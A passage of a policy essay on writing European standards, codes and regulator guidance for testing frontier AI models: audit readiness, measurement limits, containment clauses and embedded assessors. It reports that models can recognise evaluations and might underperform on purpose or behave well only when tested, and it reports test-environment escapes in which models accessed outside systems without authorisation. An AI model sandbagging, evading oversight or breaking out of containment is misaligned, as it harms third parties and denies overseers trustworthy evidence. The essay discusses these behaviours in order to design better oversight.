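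An audit system also already exists, with accreditation, impartiality rules and appeals procedures. It could check Measure 8.1 almost immediately. It is less ready for capability tests, since a qualified auditor of AI management systems may be unable to judge whether a cyber test was hard enough. Desai accepts that assessments need technical evaluators as well as assurance professionals, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Accreditation of testing laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025 looks like a better model for capability tests than certification of management systems.

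### How serious the objections are

Measurement is still immature. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, argued that precise standards are difficult for a technology as new and complex as AI, and treated general-purpose systems as a separate problem. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study in the European Commission's collection on general-purpose models, likewise describes safety benchmarks as still developing. It proposes combining two triggers, one based on a model's capabilities and one on its safety benchmark scores. This would catch a moderately capable model with poor safeguards, which a capability threshold alone would miss.

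A committee can set rules for running a test and reporting it honestly without a mature science. The arithmetic in the table is old, and SC 42 has a draft on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029-3, which ETUC reports was already at ballot in December 2025. But these methods don't help a committee choose between a limit of 5% and one of 1%, because that choice depends on how much damage a success would do, which nobody has measured.

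Developers also hold most of the expertise, and only they have unrestricted access to their models. Their staff know which prompts and tools get the best performance from a model, so they would probably dominate the detailed drafting of any standard on testing. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes that government institutes supply the missing public expertise. The UK institute's results show that people outside the companies can do the testing. But its staff can't run tests while they are resolving 400 comments on a draft standard, and JTC 21 has struggled to find enough experts even for easier subjects.

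The hardest objection to answer is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues had models judge whether records of conversations and tasks came from tests or ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. The models in that experiment are now old. The experiment also did not show that they changed their behaviour when they recognised a test, but a model has to recognise a test before it can change its behaviour in response.

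A model's ability to recognise tests undermines some types of clause more than others. If a model breaks into a practice network, it has the capability, whether or not it knew that the network was a test. If it fails, the failure may be deliberate, and testers can look for signs of this by reading the model's reasoning or training it further on the task. A clause such as "the model shall not access systems without authorisation" is harder to test, because a model might behave well only because it recognised the test. Checking compliance with such clauses therefore has to rely more on evidence from actual use. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which would weaken that evidence too.

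Tests can also cause harm. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. A committee could write a containment clause now, requiring that a test environment have no route to outside systems except those on an approved list, and that the tester try to get out of it before running the model there. Two auditors would probably agree on whether a laboratory had met the clause, and it wouldn't go out of date with the next model.

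### Fifty weeks

EN 18286 took fifty weeks to go from the start of its public enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. When the enquiry opened in October 2025, no model had beaten even the UK institute's small, weakly defended test network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat it in April 2026. By 1 December, the two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest network, which the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never beaten.

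If a committee had sent out a capability test based on the small network at the same time as EN 18286, a model would have beaten the test about halfway through the procedure. The test would still have been useful, because the purpose of a threshold is to require the developer to add safeguards once a model reaches it. But the committee would then have needed a harder test for the next level, and safeguards to go with it, while it was still processing comments on the first.

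The comparison is a little unfair to the committee, because EN 18286 was the first standard of its kind and a revision could go faster. The institute also needed only its own approval, while 34 countries have to adopt a European standard. But the objection to using standards rests largely on those differences, since a procedure that gives consumer groups, trade unions and small countries time to respond can't also keep up with models that improve this much in eight months.

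One remedy is for the standard to fix only the method (access, effort, number of attempts, reporting and containment) and refer to a list of current test networks that a public institute maintains. If the reference is dated, as the Commission's checklist favours, developers will keep using old networks until somebody revises the standard. If it is undated, the institute can change what a legal presumption depends on without a vote or an assessment by the Commission. Legislators could give the institute that power openly, which would be better than letting a committee grant it through an undated reference.

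### Codes, regulators and assessors inside the companies

A code of practice is quicker to write and revise than a standard, as the nine months of drafting showed. It can also address how a company is organised without being bound by the rules for product standards. Its weakness is verification. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups and their supporters argue that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check claims about test results, computing power and the like. The complaint is similar to the one about recruitment suppliers that assess themselves, but more is at stake.

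Regulators can do some of that checking directly. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* describes draft rules under which the European Commission could access a model's source code and weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A regulator can also publish guidance much faster than a standards body can produce a standard, and can change it after an incident. But guidance doesn't bind a court, and later officials may read the law differently, so it doesn't give companies the legal certainty they want from standards.

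Anthropic and OpenAI have recently tried something closer to permanent inspection. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

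These assessors can notice things that a visiting auditor would miss, such as a release that engineers have labelled "maintenance" or a test that the company stopped early. They can also adapt a test the week a new model appears. Unlike banks with their examiners, Anthropic and OpenAI can choose their assessors and end the arrangement. The assessors' independence therefore depends on agreements with the companies they assess, a familiar problem in auditing. Other developers have no obligation to admit assessors.

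Embedded assessment also needs auditable requirements. Without agreed criteria, a skilled assessor with full access produces an expert opinion, which can be extremely valuable, but a second expert may form a different one. OpenAI could find out how often that happens by having METR and Apollo Research separately apply the same draft clause on the cyber threshold. A committee could then use their disagreements to fix the wording before sending the clause to 34 countries.

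For now, the requirements best suited to a standard are those that don't depend on the latest model: named responsibilities, containment of tests, a minimum number of attempts, a common reporting format, and rules on assessors' access and independence. Thresholds and test networks fit better in a code or a regulator's guidance, which can be changed within weeks. The standards bodies could start on the first group without waiting for the Commission, since the accord's auditors are due by the end of December and will need something to audit against.
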